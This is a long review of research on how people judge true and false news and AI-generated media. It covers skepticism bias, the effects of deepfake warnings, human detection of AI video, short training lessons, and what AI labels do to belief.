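Pfänder and Altay also wanted to know whether people made bigger mistakes about true news or false news. They compared average ratings with perfect ones. Put every rating on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and let T be the mean rating of true items and F the mean rating of false ones. The error for true items is 1 − T, the error for false items is F, and the skepticism score is the difference:

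skepticism = (1 − T) − F

A positive skepticism score means that people doubt true news more than they believe false news. Suppose participants in one study accept 50% of true items and 20% of false ones, while those in another accept 80% and 50%. Discernment is 30 percentage points in both studies, but the skepticism score is +30 in the first (50 − 20) and −30 in the second (20 − 50).

In signal detection theory, response bias (c) measures much the same thing, but calculating it requires individual answers, and Pfänder and Altay had only average ratings for many of the studies. They calculated d' and c for the studies with individual data, and their main findings held.

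Across all the studies, the skepticism score averaged 0.32 standard deviations, a small lean toward doubting true news more than believing false news. Before weighting for study size, the mean rating was 0.60 for true items and 0.36 for false ones, so the errors were 0.40 and 0.36. Among participants with individual data, 59% leaned this way and 35% leaned the other way.

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, found no overall lean toward belief or disbelief. They pooled 256,337 judgements by 11,561 Americans in 31 experiments and analysed them with signal detection theory. Participants correctly judged 68.5% of true headlines and 67.2% of false ones. Some experiments showed a lean toward belief and others a lean toward disbelief.

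Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Sultan and colleagues converted every rating into a verdict of true or false. Suppose a participant rates a true headline "somewhat accurate", the third of four points, and a false headline "not at all accurate", the lowest. Sultan's method counts both verdicts as correct and records no lean. On Pfänder and Altay's scale, the first rating is a third of the scale short of perfect and the second is perfect, so the participant counts as skeptical. Pfänder and Altay found that the lean they measured came partly from wrong verdicts and partly from differences in confidence like this one.

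The lean also varied with the answers that researchers offered and the way they displayed the news:

| Studies in the meta-analysis | Average skepticism score |
|---|---|
| Four-point scale | 0.51 |
| Yes-or-no answer | 0.22 |
| Seven-point scale | 0.01 |
| Headline only | 0.23 |
| Headline and picture | 0.45 |
| Headline, picture and opening lines | 0.56 |

Each row averages a different set of studies, so other differences between those studies could explain the gap between rows. But a headline with a picture and opening lines looks like a Facebook post, and people tell pollsters they trust news less on social media. Some of the lean toward disbelief may therefore come from doubt about social media rather than about news.

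### How the choice of headlines creates a lean

Most researchers take their false headlines from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, and their true ones from mainstream outlets. If the false headlines are unusually outlandish, people will reject them easily and seem skeptical, even if their standards are no stricter than usual.

A reader who accepts any headline whose impression of truth is above zero can get opposite skepticism scores depending on which headlines a researcher picks. If the false headlines are blatant, with an average impression of −1, and the true ones are only mildly convincing, averaging +0.3, the reader accepts 62% of the true headlines and 16% of the false ones, for a skepticism score of +22 points. If the false headlines are subtle, averaging −0.3, and the true ones are obvious, averaging +1, the same reader accepts 84% of the true headlines and 38% of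 the false ones, for a score of −22. Using c wouldn't solve this problem, because c measures the reader's cut-off from the midpoint between the true and false items, and the choice of headlines moves that midpoint.

Real experiments show a similar reversal. In three papers in the meta-analysis, researchers collected headlines automatically as outlets published them, and fact-checkers or the researchers judged whether they were true soon afterwards. The 10,170 participants, all in the United States, were worse than average at telling true from false, and they leaned toward believing the headlines. This is the best reason to doubt that people are generally too skeptical of news.

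Most experiments also show participants equal numbers of true and false headlines. False news makes up a far smaller share of what people see in daily life, as *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* acknowledges, and participants who notice the difference may become more suspicious. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) varied the share of false headlines shown to 2,735 Americans from 17% to 83%. The higher the share, the less participants trusted the news.

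In a 2023 version of the paper, Altay and colleagues reported that as the share of false headlines rose, people's discernment stayed the same but they became more overconfident in it. They also reported that people leaned toward disbelief at every share of false headlines, and more strongly at higher shares. If that is right, an even mix of true and false headlines can strengthen the lean but can't be its only cause, since people leaned that way when only 17% of the headlines were false. But the 2023 title ended with "Fuels Skepticism in News Judgment", and the published title ends with "Fuels Overconfidence", so the finding about skepticism needs caution.

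Asking people whether a headline is accurate may itself affect their answer. It probably improves discernment, because people scrolling through a feed often aren't thinking about accuracy, but it may also make them more suspicious. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* describes an experiment in which rushed participants were worse at telling true news from false but were still just as inclined to answer "false". Because participants were asked to judge the news, the experiment doesn't show how suspicious people are when nobody asks.

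Where participants live seems to matter less. In Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis, discernment was higher in American samples (1.22) than elsewhere (0.99), but skepticism was about the same, so it is not peculiar to Americans. It could easily be different in Asia and Africa, though, since only 6% of participants were in Asia and 2% in Africa, compared with about 34% in the United States and 54% in Europe.

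### More doubt about unwelcome news

Comparing congenial with uncongenial news avoids many of these problems. The same people usually rate both kinds on the same scale. The same story can also be congenial to Republicans and uncongenial to Democrats if it makes Republicans look good, so its quality can't explain why one group doubts it more than the other.

In the fourteen papers in the meta-analysis that allowed a comparison of congenial and uncongenial news, people were about equally good at separating true stories from false ones whichever side the stories favoured, but they rated uncongenial stories, both true and false, as less accurate. Discernment differed by only 0.08 between the two kinds of news, which could easily be chance. Skepticism differed by 0.78, more than any of the gaps between kinds of study in the table. The skepticism score was −0.20 for congenial news, not significantly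 different from zero, and 0.58 for uncongenial news.

Pfänder and Altay concluded that people are too skeptical of news they disagree with but not gullible about news they agree with. The evidence that people are more skeptical of news they disagree with is stronger than the evidence for that full conclusion. The confidence interval for news people agree with runs from −0.42 to 0.01, where negative values mean believing too readily, so people may well be somewhat too ready to believe it. The zero point, which marks no bias either way, also depends on which headlines researchers chose. Without politically neutral headlines for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the difference is extra doubt about news people disagree with and how much is extra belief in news they agree with.

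*Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* reports the same pattern for statements by politicians instead of headlines. Political agreement had an effect of about 0.66 on how readily people believed the statements, but only about 0.08 on how well they told true ones from false ones. The pattern also appears outside party politics. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* describes a study that compared people's response bias for claims supporting COVID-19 vaccines with their response bias for claims opposing them. The difference between the two predicted who would fall for misinformation better than discernment did. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, treat such a difference as a third quantity, separate from discernment and overall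 response bias.

This is good evidence of selective disbelief, but people's prior beliefs could explain it just as well as their wishes could. Paying people to be accurate has not settled the question, because it reduces partisan disagreement by very different amounts in different studies, according to *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*. Overconfidence is another possible cause. PsyPost reported on experiments by Bertram Gawronski and two colleagues, who thought that people more readily accepted claims that suited their views because they did not recognise the limits of their knowledge.

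### Familiarity and reflective thinking

Sultan and colleagues suggested that familiarity could also explain some or all of the political bias. Their participants, too, called headlines true more often when the headlines suited their politics, with no clear difference in how well they told true from false. This bias was similar among Democrats and Republicans. But people were also much more likely to call a headline true if they said it was familiar, whether or not it was true, and they may see more news that suits their side. However, only six of the 31 experiments had asked about familiarity, and people may think they have seen a headline before because it sounds right to them.

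Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were better at telling true headlines from false ones. Those who got every question right had a discernment score (d') 0.66 higher than those who got none right, a large difference given the average of 1.19. Reflective participants were also somewhat more inclined to call headlines false. Formal education had no clear link with discernment, but participants with more of it were slightly more inclined to call headlines true.

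Sultan and colleagues also found that reflective people favoured headlines that suited their politics slightly more than other people did, a pattern researchers call motivated reflection. They recommended caution because the effect was small. Batailler and colleagues had earlier found the bias equally strong in reflective and unreflective people, and some studies with large representative samples have found no such pattern. Despite its name, motivated reflection is not direct evidence of a motive, since reflective people might also know more about politics and have firmer expectations about what is likely to be true.

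Democrats were better than Republicans at telling true news from false, but the test may not have been equally hard for both groups. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* cites research finding that more than 90% of articles from fake news sites before the 2016 US election were pro-Trump. If researchers choose false headlines in similar proportions, Republicans will have a harder test because they must reject more false headlines that favor their side.

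### Trust and discernment in 19 countries

Neither meta-analysis compares people who trust the media with people who don't. Gehle and colleagues measured media trust in their 2022 survey about the war in Ukraine. Participants rated ten claims, five favourable to Russia and five unfavourable, with true and false claims in each group.

Gehle and colleagues measured discernment as the probability that a person would rate a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. The average was 61.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. This average may understate people's discernment because the researchers counted the statement that Russia was committing genocide in Ukraine as false on the grounds that it was unverified, and participants believed it more than five of the six true claims.

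News habits made little difference to how well people told true news from false. People who relied on newspapers very often did 1.6 percentage points better than those who never did. People who often got news through messaging apps did worse by the same amount, and watching television news made no clear difference.

Gehle and colleagues found no link between press freedom and overall discernment. They reported that people in countries with a freer press were better at judging pro-Russian claims, but the estimated advantage was less than one point, and they did not mark it as statistically significant. Press freedom was more clearly linked to response bias, with people in these countries more likely to reject pro-Russian claims, whether true or false. Gehle and colleagues suggested that politicians and journalists there were more united in criticising Russia, which would make false pro-Russian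 claims easier to spot and true ones harder to accept.

The most trusting participants were only about 1.3 points better at telling true claims from false ones than the least trusting, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how inclined they were to reject claims overall. But they differed in which claims they rejected. Among the most trusting, c, which measures the inclination to reject, was 0.23 higher for pro-Russian claims and 0.24 lower for anti-Russian claims, even after the researchers allowed for people's attitudes to the war.

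The people who distrusted the media were less likely to believe claims that fitted the mainstream coverage, which was mostly critical of Russia, and more likely to believe claims that went against it, so they were not more skeptical in general. A single survey on one subject can't show that distrust caused this, since people may instead have come to distrust the media because they rejected its account of the war.

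## What general warnings about fakes do to belief

Unlike a survey, an experiment can show how doubt affects belief, because researchers can randomly choose which participants to make more doubtful. They tell some that fakes exist and are hard to spot, tell the others nothing, and compare what the two groups then believe.

A general warning leaves people knowing that anything might be fabricated, which is roughly what most of the public now knows about AI. Unlike a label on a single post, it doesn't identify which item is fake, and it doesn't show anyone how to check.

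### A warning above a political video

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, reported two experiments from 2020, when political deepfakes were still rare. In the first, they hired an actor to play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. They also made a deepfake of the speech by laying a computer-generated copy of the actor's face over his own. Each of 1,396 Americans watched one version. Half also saw a warning above the clip that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes, which could make people "appear to say things they've never said".

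Participants later rated how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a seven-point scale. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points among those who had watched the deepfake and by 0.73 points among those who had watched the real speech. The difference between the two increases could be chance, but a useful warning would have raised the rating more for the deepfake. The warning didn't help people tell the two versions apart, and it couldn't have made them worse at it, because people who got no warning couldn't do it either.

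Among those who watched the deepfake, the warning made more people unsure, and it also raised the share who agreed that the video was fake from 24.2% to 35.4%. The share who disagreed fell from 43.7% to 25.7%, and the rest were undecided.

In the second experiment, Ternovski and colleagues used a real but surprising clip from a 2002 debate for governor of Massachusetts, in which the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. They showed it, with or without the warning, to 1,925 people who knew that Romney was a Republican. The warning raised belief that the clip was a deepfake by 0.26 points. Among those who saw the warning, 34.6% agreed that the clip was fake, compared with 24.2% of those who did not.

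The warning also changed what people believed about Romney. When participants were asked whether he had ever supported women's access to abortion, the share who said yes was 14.1 percentage points lower among those who had been warned. When they had to name three facts about him in their own words, the share who described him as supporting abortion rights was only 3.1 points lower.

The warning gave people a reason to trust the recording less, and a Bayesian who did so would also have relied more on prior beliefs. People who know that Romney is a Republican would probably start out doubting that he had supported abortion rights. Ternovski and colleagues picked the clip because it was out of character. A warning may well reduce belief less when a recording shows someone saying what people expect.

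Ternovski and colleagues could not test whether the extra doubt was motivated. They had planned to do so with Romney, but by the time they ran the study he had become a polarizing figure among Republicans, so they could no longer infer from a participant's party whether the participant supported him. The fictional politician had no party. The two experiments therefore support Chesney and Citron's prediction of general doubt about real recordings, but do not test their prediction about motivated reasoners.

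The size of the effect is also uncertain. The warning appeared directly above the clip, so viewers might reasonably have taken it as a sign that this particular video was suspect. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledged that people usually learn about deepfakes from the news, often long before they see a video that matters. They also cautioned against applying the result to calmer ways of informing people, since their message imitated alarmist press coverage.

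A general warning does more harm when fakes are rare. Suppose it makes viewers 11 percentage points more likely to call a deepfake fake, as in the first experiment, and 10 points more likely to call a real video fake, as with the Romney video. If half of 1,000 videos are fake, the average viewer catches 55 more fakes and wrongly rejects 50 more real videos. If only 50 are fake, the viewer catches about 6 more fakes and wrongly rejects 95 more real videos.

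### How well people detect AI video unaided

A warning can make people more discerning only if they can spot signs of fakery when they look. In the early 2020s they often could, at least when the fake showed a familiar person. In *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) tested people on speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In one experiment, participants correctly identified 86% of the real videos, 83% of deepfakes voiced by an actor, and 72% of deepfakes with a computer-generated voice, made with the best tools then available.

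In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, sound greatly improved accuracy, which was 57% with only a transcript, 64% with silent video and 86% with video and sound. People relied more on how a politician spoke than on what the politician said.

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative recent measurement of how well people tell real videos from AI-generated ones. In November 2025, 973 American adults watched 18 silent videos of everyday scenes, such as people cooking or glaciers melting. Half were real, and half came from AI video generators, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3. Participants got 62.5% right, with a d' (a measure of ability to tell the two kinds apart, where 0 is chance) of 0.66. They were almost equally accurate on real videos (63.5%) and AI videos (61.5%), so they had no overall lean toward answering "real" or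 "AI".

This accuracy is close to the 64% that Groh and colleagues found for silent video, but the similarity doesn't show that detection has held steady, because Groh's participants judged the faces of two presidents while Xue's judged scenes without anyone they knew. The generators are also a year old now.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that people's ability to spot a fake clip depended heavily on how it was made. Their 87 viewers, none of them professionals in AI or video, judged 36 silent clips and were right 60% of the time. They recognized as fake 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. They called the other 57% of the Veo clips real, compared with 64% of the genuine footage, so they could barely tell the two apart. The study used just six clips per technique,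 so the percentages could easily change with a different selection.

In the experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers answered "real" slightly more than half the time, averaged over real and AI clips. The researchers' conclusion that viewers were biased toward assuming that videos were synthetic therefore doesn't hold for the experiment as a whole. It does hold for nature footage, where viewers recognized only about 48% of the genuine clips as real.

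Other recent work suggests why looking harder may not help. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which 40 people watched real and AI videos, either normally or while trying to spot the AI ones. When asked to spot the AI videos, people moved their eyes more actively and spent less effort on each point. But they looked at real and AI videos in the same way, so nothing in the AI videos seemed to be catching their attention.

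When viewers do notice a flaw in a video, it may have little to do with fabrication. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, found that viewers considered an educational video less credible when it had flaws left by deepfake software, but also when the researchers had added a ghostly double image to a genuine recording. They collected these data in 2023, when deepfakes had more visible flaws. People who judge by flaws will do worse as generators improve, and will still doubt genuine footage from a bad camera.

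Xue and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in each judgement. Average confidence was 63.7%, close to the average accuracy of 62.5%, because large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The least accurate quarter of participants got 45% right and were 62% sure, while the most accurate quarter got 82% right and were only 67% sure. Some of that contrast is luck, because 18 videos are too few to measure anyone's ability well. Lucky and unlucky guesses alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual figure was just under 14. Still, confidence varied so little between the groups that it was a poor guide to who was right.

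### What prompting suspicion adds

Without a warning, people may not notice a good deepfake. Lewis et al. (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed some participants a set of videos that included a high-quality deepfake and others only authentic videos. In the first group, 32.9% noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% in the second. The experiment had 1,093 participants, all in Britain, according to PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings*.

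Lewis et al. correctly told another group that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked only the deepfake, and everyone else wrongly identified at least one genuine video as fake. A person who chose one video at random would be right 20% of the time, though the comparison is rough because participants could choose several.

Groh and colleagues tested a subtler prompt. They showed 200 people political speeches as text, audio or video and asked what came to mind, without mentioning fakes. Participants voiced suspicion of 32.4% of the deepfake videos with sound and 6% of the real ones, which suggests some skill at spotting fakes but a strong tendency to trust. The researchers had first shown some participants an obvious fake, in which a man's face and glasses changed shape. These participants voiced suspicion of later fakes 7.4 percentage points more often, a difference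 that just missed statistical significance, and of genuine speeches 6.3 points more often. The second increase is large, given that participants overall suspected only 5% to 9% of genuine speeches, depending on the format.

Ideally, people would become more suspicious as fakes became more common. In a further experiment with 1,006 people, Groh and colleagues made either 4 or 16 of 20 speeches fake and didn't tell participants which. For the reader in the earlier worked example, the best cut-off would rise from about −1.3 with 4 fakes to +1.3 with 16. Participants instead said "fake" slightly less often when most speeches were fake, which made them 7.2 points more accurate on the real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on the fakes.

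Groh and colleagues suggested that people hesitate to answer "fake" so often because they don't expect fakes to be so common. Participants also got no feedback, so they had little chance to learn how common the fakes were. By contrast, participants in a study by Altay and colleagues trusted the news less as the share of false headlines rose. Suspicion seems to depend on what people notice or hear about fakes, and only loosely on how many there are.

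Seeing a deepfake can also leave people unsure without deceiving them. In 2020 the communication researchers Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested a deepfake of Barack Obama voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele. According to a summary by Groh and colleagues, viewers were more likely to feel uncertain than to be misled. Vaccari and Chadwick also linked this uncertainty to lower trust in news on social media. Uncertainty about a fake video is better than belief in it, so the main worry is that the doubt spreads to news that people have no reason to doubt. But the evidence that uncertainty lowers trust is weaker than the evidence for the video's own effect, because people who feel uncertain may differ in other ways from people who don't.

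Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024), in *After Deception*, studied what happens when people learn that they have been fooled. They gave 951 Germans either a real item or a deepfake, as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video, and then told them which it was. Those given a deepfake rated media as less credible afterwards, whatever the format, and those given a real item did not. But people's confidence in their own ability to tell real from fake changed in both groups.

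Less confidence isn't necessarily bad. If everyone in Xue and colleagues' experiment had become 10 points less confident, the weakest quarter would have judged their own ability more accurately and the strongest quarter less accurately. Weikmann and colleagues measured credibility and confidence, so their results can't show whether the people they fooled became better at spotting the next fake.

### Warnings about false news in text

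*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the first large experiments on warnings about fake news, run in May 2017 with 2,994 Americans from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of them read a general warning modelled on advice that Facebook had just put at the top of its users' feeds. Participants then rated six false political headlines and three true ones. The general warning modestly reduced belief in the false headlines, but it also reduced belief in the true ones. Tags on particular false headlines reduced belief in them somewhat more than the general warning did, and had no measurable effect on belief in untagged headlines.

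Toni van der Meer, Michael Hameleers and Jakob Ohme tested the side effect directly in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* (2023). They had 1,305 participants rate accurate news after seeing different kinds of messages, and found that warnings about the threat of misinformation could prime distrust of authentic news. Because they measured only belief in accurate news, they could not say whether, or how much, the warnings would also have protected people from false news. Real readers can also consider an outlet's reputation, but the articles in the study carried no information about the source and covered just two topics, as PsyPost's *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust* points out.

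The broadest test is by Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. In autumn 2022 they recruited 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong and showed most of them two posts on a mock Facebook page. The posts were fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage of the misinformation problem, which is the closest of the three to a general warning. Each type came in a standard version and one meant to cause less distrust. Everyone then rated three true claims and two invented ones on a four-point scale.

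The table gives the effects in points on that scale, compared with a control group. A dash means the researchers found no statistically significant effect.

| Posts | Belief in false claims, US | Doubt of true claims, US | Belief in false claims, Poland | Doubt of true claims, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check stressing who made the claim | −0.35 | +0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check stressing the claim itself | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | +0.16 |
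| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips for spotting bias | – | +0.10 | – | +0.16 |
| Coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | +0.13 | – | +0.13 |
| Coverage adding that misinformation is limited | −0.27 | +0.13 | – | +0.14 |

In the United States, ordinary coverage of misinformation reduced belief in true claims about as much as in false ones, which is very close to blanket skepticism. In Poland, it made people doubt true claims without clearly reducing belief in false ones, and discernment got worse. Only the fact-checks improved discernment, and only in the United States. None of the posts had a significant effect in Hong Kong, where the sample was younger.

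Surprisingly, the reassuring coverage raised doubt just as much. Hoes and colleagues suggested that it was too vague because it described misinformation as limited without giving a number. Many participants may not have taken in the message, since more than a third of the whole sample failed a question checking whether they had.

Hameleers and van der Meer (2026; first published online in 2023) tested a similar remedy with 1,105 Americans in *Striking the balance between fake and real*. Some participants read a conventional warning, while others were also told that honest information is much more common than the fakes. Neither warning improved discernment overall. The effects on belief in true and false statements depended on how much people already trusted the media, so the same message may usefully caution trusting readers but have a different effect on those who already doubt everything.

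Participants in Hoes and colleagues' experiments became more doubtful of particular claims, but most of the posts did not change how much they trusted journalists, scientists or other institutions. We can therefore learn a good deal from warning experiments about momentary suspicion, but less about the settled distrust that some people bring to all news.

### Which kinds of doubt the experiments could detect

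Most of these experiments found blanket skepticism, partly because they were well suited to detecting it. Many lacked features needed to detect the other kinds of change, such as an unwarned comparison group or true items that would please some participants and displease others.

| Experiment | What participants judged | Could it detect better discernment? | Could it detect selective disbelief? |
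|---|---|---|---|
| Ternovski and colleagues, fictional politician | One video, real or deepfake | Yes | No, he had no party |
| Ternovski and colleagues, Romney | One real video | No | No, he divided his own party |
| Lewis et al., warned group | Four real videos and one deepfake | No, nobody did the same task unwarned | No |
| Clayton and colleagues | Six false headlines and three true ones | Yes | Only for false headlines |
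| Hoes and colleagues | Three true claims and two false ones | Yes | No, both parties found the claims equally plausible |

Clayton and colleagues came closest to testing selective disbelief. Half of their false headlines were favourable to Donald Trump and half were unfavourable, and the effects of the warning and the tags generally did not depend on whether a headline suited the reader's politics. This is evidence against the idea that people use warnings chiefly as an excuse to reject what they dislike, but it is limited because the researchers balanced only the false headlines in this way. A politician who calls a genuine recording fake needs supporters to reject an unwelcome truth, and the study used too few true headlines, only three, to tell us much about whether a warning makes that easier.

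None of the experiments in the table could establish calibrated skepticism either, because participants did not give probabilities and the researchers chose the share of false items. The experiments can show that a warning moved people's cut-off for believing an item, but not whether the new cut-off suits the share of false items they see in daily life.

### How long the doubt lasts

Most of these researchers measured belief within minutes of the warning. Hoes and colleagues questioned their American participants again a week later, and by then all the effects had disappeared, including the extra doubt about true claims and the reduced belief in false ones. Ternovski and colleagues did not question theirs again, so nobody knows whether the warned group still had the wrong idea about Romney a week later.

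In a newer experiment in the United States and the Netherlands, media literacy warnings had almost no measurable effect, even at the time, on how people responded to deepfakes of politicians, according to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*. Fact-checks made people less likely to believe that the videos were real but did not repair the politicians' reputations, although the bad feeling had largely faded by the end of the week. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* describes people who were still influenced by a deepfaked confession after being warned that the video was fake. People can evidently doubt a video and still be influenced by it.

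The suspicion had faded after a week, which is reassuring if people see only one warning. Outside an experiment, though, people hear about fakes repeatedly. Ternovski and colleagues suggested that more warnings might make people even more skeptical, but also that people might react less strongly to warnings once they were used to deepfakes. Hoes and colleagues' participants saw two posts on one occasion, whereas someone who reads about AI fakes every few days may never go a week without a reminder, so their suspicion may not wear off.

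## Training, labels and trusted outlets

General warnings make people aware of fakes but don't show them how to recognise one, which may be why the main result is doubt about everything. Researchers have therefore tried teaching people which flaws to look for and labelling individual images and videos. Readers can also rely on an outlet with a good record instead of judging each item themselves, and an experiment at a German newspaper tested whether awareness of fakes makes them more likely to do so.

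### Short lessons in spotting AI images

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans. One was a set of written tips about common errors in AI images, such as merged fingers, overly perfect skin, objects that couldn't work and impossible reflections. Another illustrated each tip with an example, such as a man brushing his teeth whose reflection held the toothbrush in the wrong hand. A third turned the illustrated tips into a game that gave players 30 seconds to click on each error.

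The other two lessons contained no tips. In one, participants judged ten images as real or fake and learned after each whether they were right. In the other, they read a paragraph on how image generators work. Everyone, including a group that had no lesson, then judged 15 new images, ten of them AI-generated and five real photographs. Geissler and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 600 people, this time registering their predictions in advance.

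| Lesson | AI images recognised, first experiment | Real photos accepted, first experiment | AI images recognised, repeat | Real photos accepted, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 84% | 68% | 83% |
| Written tips | 69% | 83% | 80% | 78% |
| Tips with examples | 74% | 80% | 81% | 83% |
| Tips as a game | 66% | 81% | 78% | 75% |
| Practice with feedback | 60% | 84% | 69% | 85% |
| How generators work | 64% | 84% | 72% | 80% |

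The illustrated tips worked best, raising recognition of AI images by 13 percentage points in both experiments. The written tips also clearly helped in both experiments, but the game clearly helped only in the repeat.

Geissler and colleagues concluded that people could learn to spot fakes without losing trust in real images, but their evidence for the claim about trust is weaker. They had decided to treat acceptance of real photos as unchanged only if they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points, and they couldn't do so for any lesson. In the first experiment, the plausible effect of the illustrated tips ranged from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9. In the repeat experiment, the tips led to almost no loss, but people who had played the game accepted clearly fewer real photos.

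The averages convert roughly into the two scores from signal detection theory. The illustrated tips raised d' from about 1.28 to 1.49 in the first experiment and from 1.45 to 1.84 in the repeat, so people did become more discerning. But c also rose, by 0.26 and 0.20, so they caught some of the extra fakes only because they were readier to call any image fake. In the repeat, the game left d' almost unchanged (1.43, against 1.45 with no lesson) and raised c by 0.29, so its players caught 9 percentage points more of the fakes purely by becoming more suspicious.

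Two-thirds of the test images were fake, so people could score higher by being more suspicious. In the first experiment, the illustrated tips raised overall accuracy from about 69% to 76%. If only 5% of the images had been fake, and people had judged real and fake images as accurately as they did in the experiment, the tips would have lowered accuracy from 83% to 80%. The same calculation with results from the repeat experiment leaves accuracy at 83%. A lesson like this is therefore most useful to people who see a lot of fakes.

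Earlier lessons on AI images had made people more doubtful of real ones, and Geissler and colleagues suggested several reasons why their own lesson mostly hadn't. In one earlier study, participants judged news headlines together with images, so their beliefs about the news could affect their answers. Another trained people repeatedly on AI-generated faces without showing them any real ones during the training. Geissler and colleagues instead gave a single brief lesson and tested people on a wide range of scenes.

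The lack of real examples can't be the whole explanation, because the illustrated tips also showed only fakes. Practice with feedback, the only lesson to include real photographs, didn't reduce trust in real photographs in either experiment. It also didn't help people catch fakes, perhaps because ten images were too few to learn from. Nobody in these experiments received both the tips and real photographs for comparison.

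Two weeks later, participants judged a new set of images. In the first experiment, no group that had been given a lesson was still clearly better than the group that had none. In the repeat, those who had seen the illustrated tips still recognised 78% of the fakes, compared with 69% in the group that had no lesson. The two experiments gave different results, but the benefit may last longer than the suspicion caused by warnings, which had gone within a week in the American part of Hoes and colleagues' study.

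The lessons can also go out of date. Geissler and colleagues made most of their examples with DALL-E 3, an image generator from 2023. Someone who has learned to look for extra fingers may take a well-drawn hand as a sign that a picture is real. The tips are easy to update, but only while generators leave flaws that an ordinary viewer can see.

### Knowing how fakes are made

Learning how image generators work did not clearly improve participants' judgement in those experiments. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) had found much the same with news in *Echoes of Doubt*. In November 2023 they showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to produce a fake report that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. Others watched a video about using the same tools for art, and a control group watched nothing. Everyone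 then judged four true news items and four false ones made with AI.

The groups did not differ in how well they told true items from false ones. Participants were close to guessing throughout, with an average d' of 0.15. Those who had watched the disinformation video called roughly 4 percentage points more of the items fake, true and false alike. Many of them wrote that the video had scared them or that they no longer knew what to believe. The art video had a slightly smaller effect, which could have been chance.

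The evidence that the video increased blanket skepticism is weak. The analysis that found the increase treated every rating as a separate observation, although each person gave eight. When Tulin and colleagues calculated one response bias score per person, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. Tulin and colleagues are more confident that the video failed to improve discernment than that it did harm.

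Psychologists have had better results with inoculation, which shows people a weakened example of a deceptive technique before they meet the real thing. In the online game *Bad News*, players learn the tricks of misinformation by playing someone who spreads it. Geissler and colleagues cite research in which inoculation through a game reduced the credibility of misinformation more than inoculation through graphics, and neither harmed the credibility of accurate information. They think their own game did less well because its points and timer only kept people's attention, whereas players of *Bad News* learn from what they do in the game. But inoculation mostly teaches people about manipulative tactics, and a fabricated photograph of a politician at a dinner may use none, so the viewer would have to spot the fabrication itself.

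### What an AI label does to a post

Labels save people from having to spot AI-generated images themselves. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. But an AI label describes only how someone made an image, and people can illustrate a true story with an AI image or a false one with a genuine photograph.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether people judge a claim's truth separately from whether its image was made by AI. They showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Half the posts had AI images and half had images made by people, and half the claims in each group were true. One of the true claims with an AI image was that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*. One of the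 false ones was that a mob of migrants had stormed a hospital in Birmingham, England. Some participants saw no labels, while others saw the AI images labeled "AI-Generated".

Participants treated the label on AI images as a sign that the accompanying claim was false. They were better at rejecting false claims with labelled images, but also less willing to believe true ones. People who saw these labels in their feed were also more likely to believe false claims that came with unlabelled, human-made images. The labels did not affect belief in true claims with human-made images.

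These effects were small. Participants rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the images were labelled and 82.1% when they weren't. Average d' was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a decline that only just reached statistical significance. Response bias didn't change, so the labels moved suspicion from some posts to others without increasing it overall or making judgements more accurate.

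Labels could hardly have helped people judge whether claims were true in this experiment, because exactly half the AI images accompanied true claims, so knowing how an image was made gave no information about the claim. Outside the experiment, a label might be informative. If false posts used AI images twice as often as true ones, a label should halve the odds that a claim is true, and a reader would be right to take it into account. No one has a good estimate of that ratio for an ordinary social media feed.

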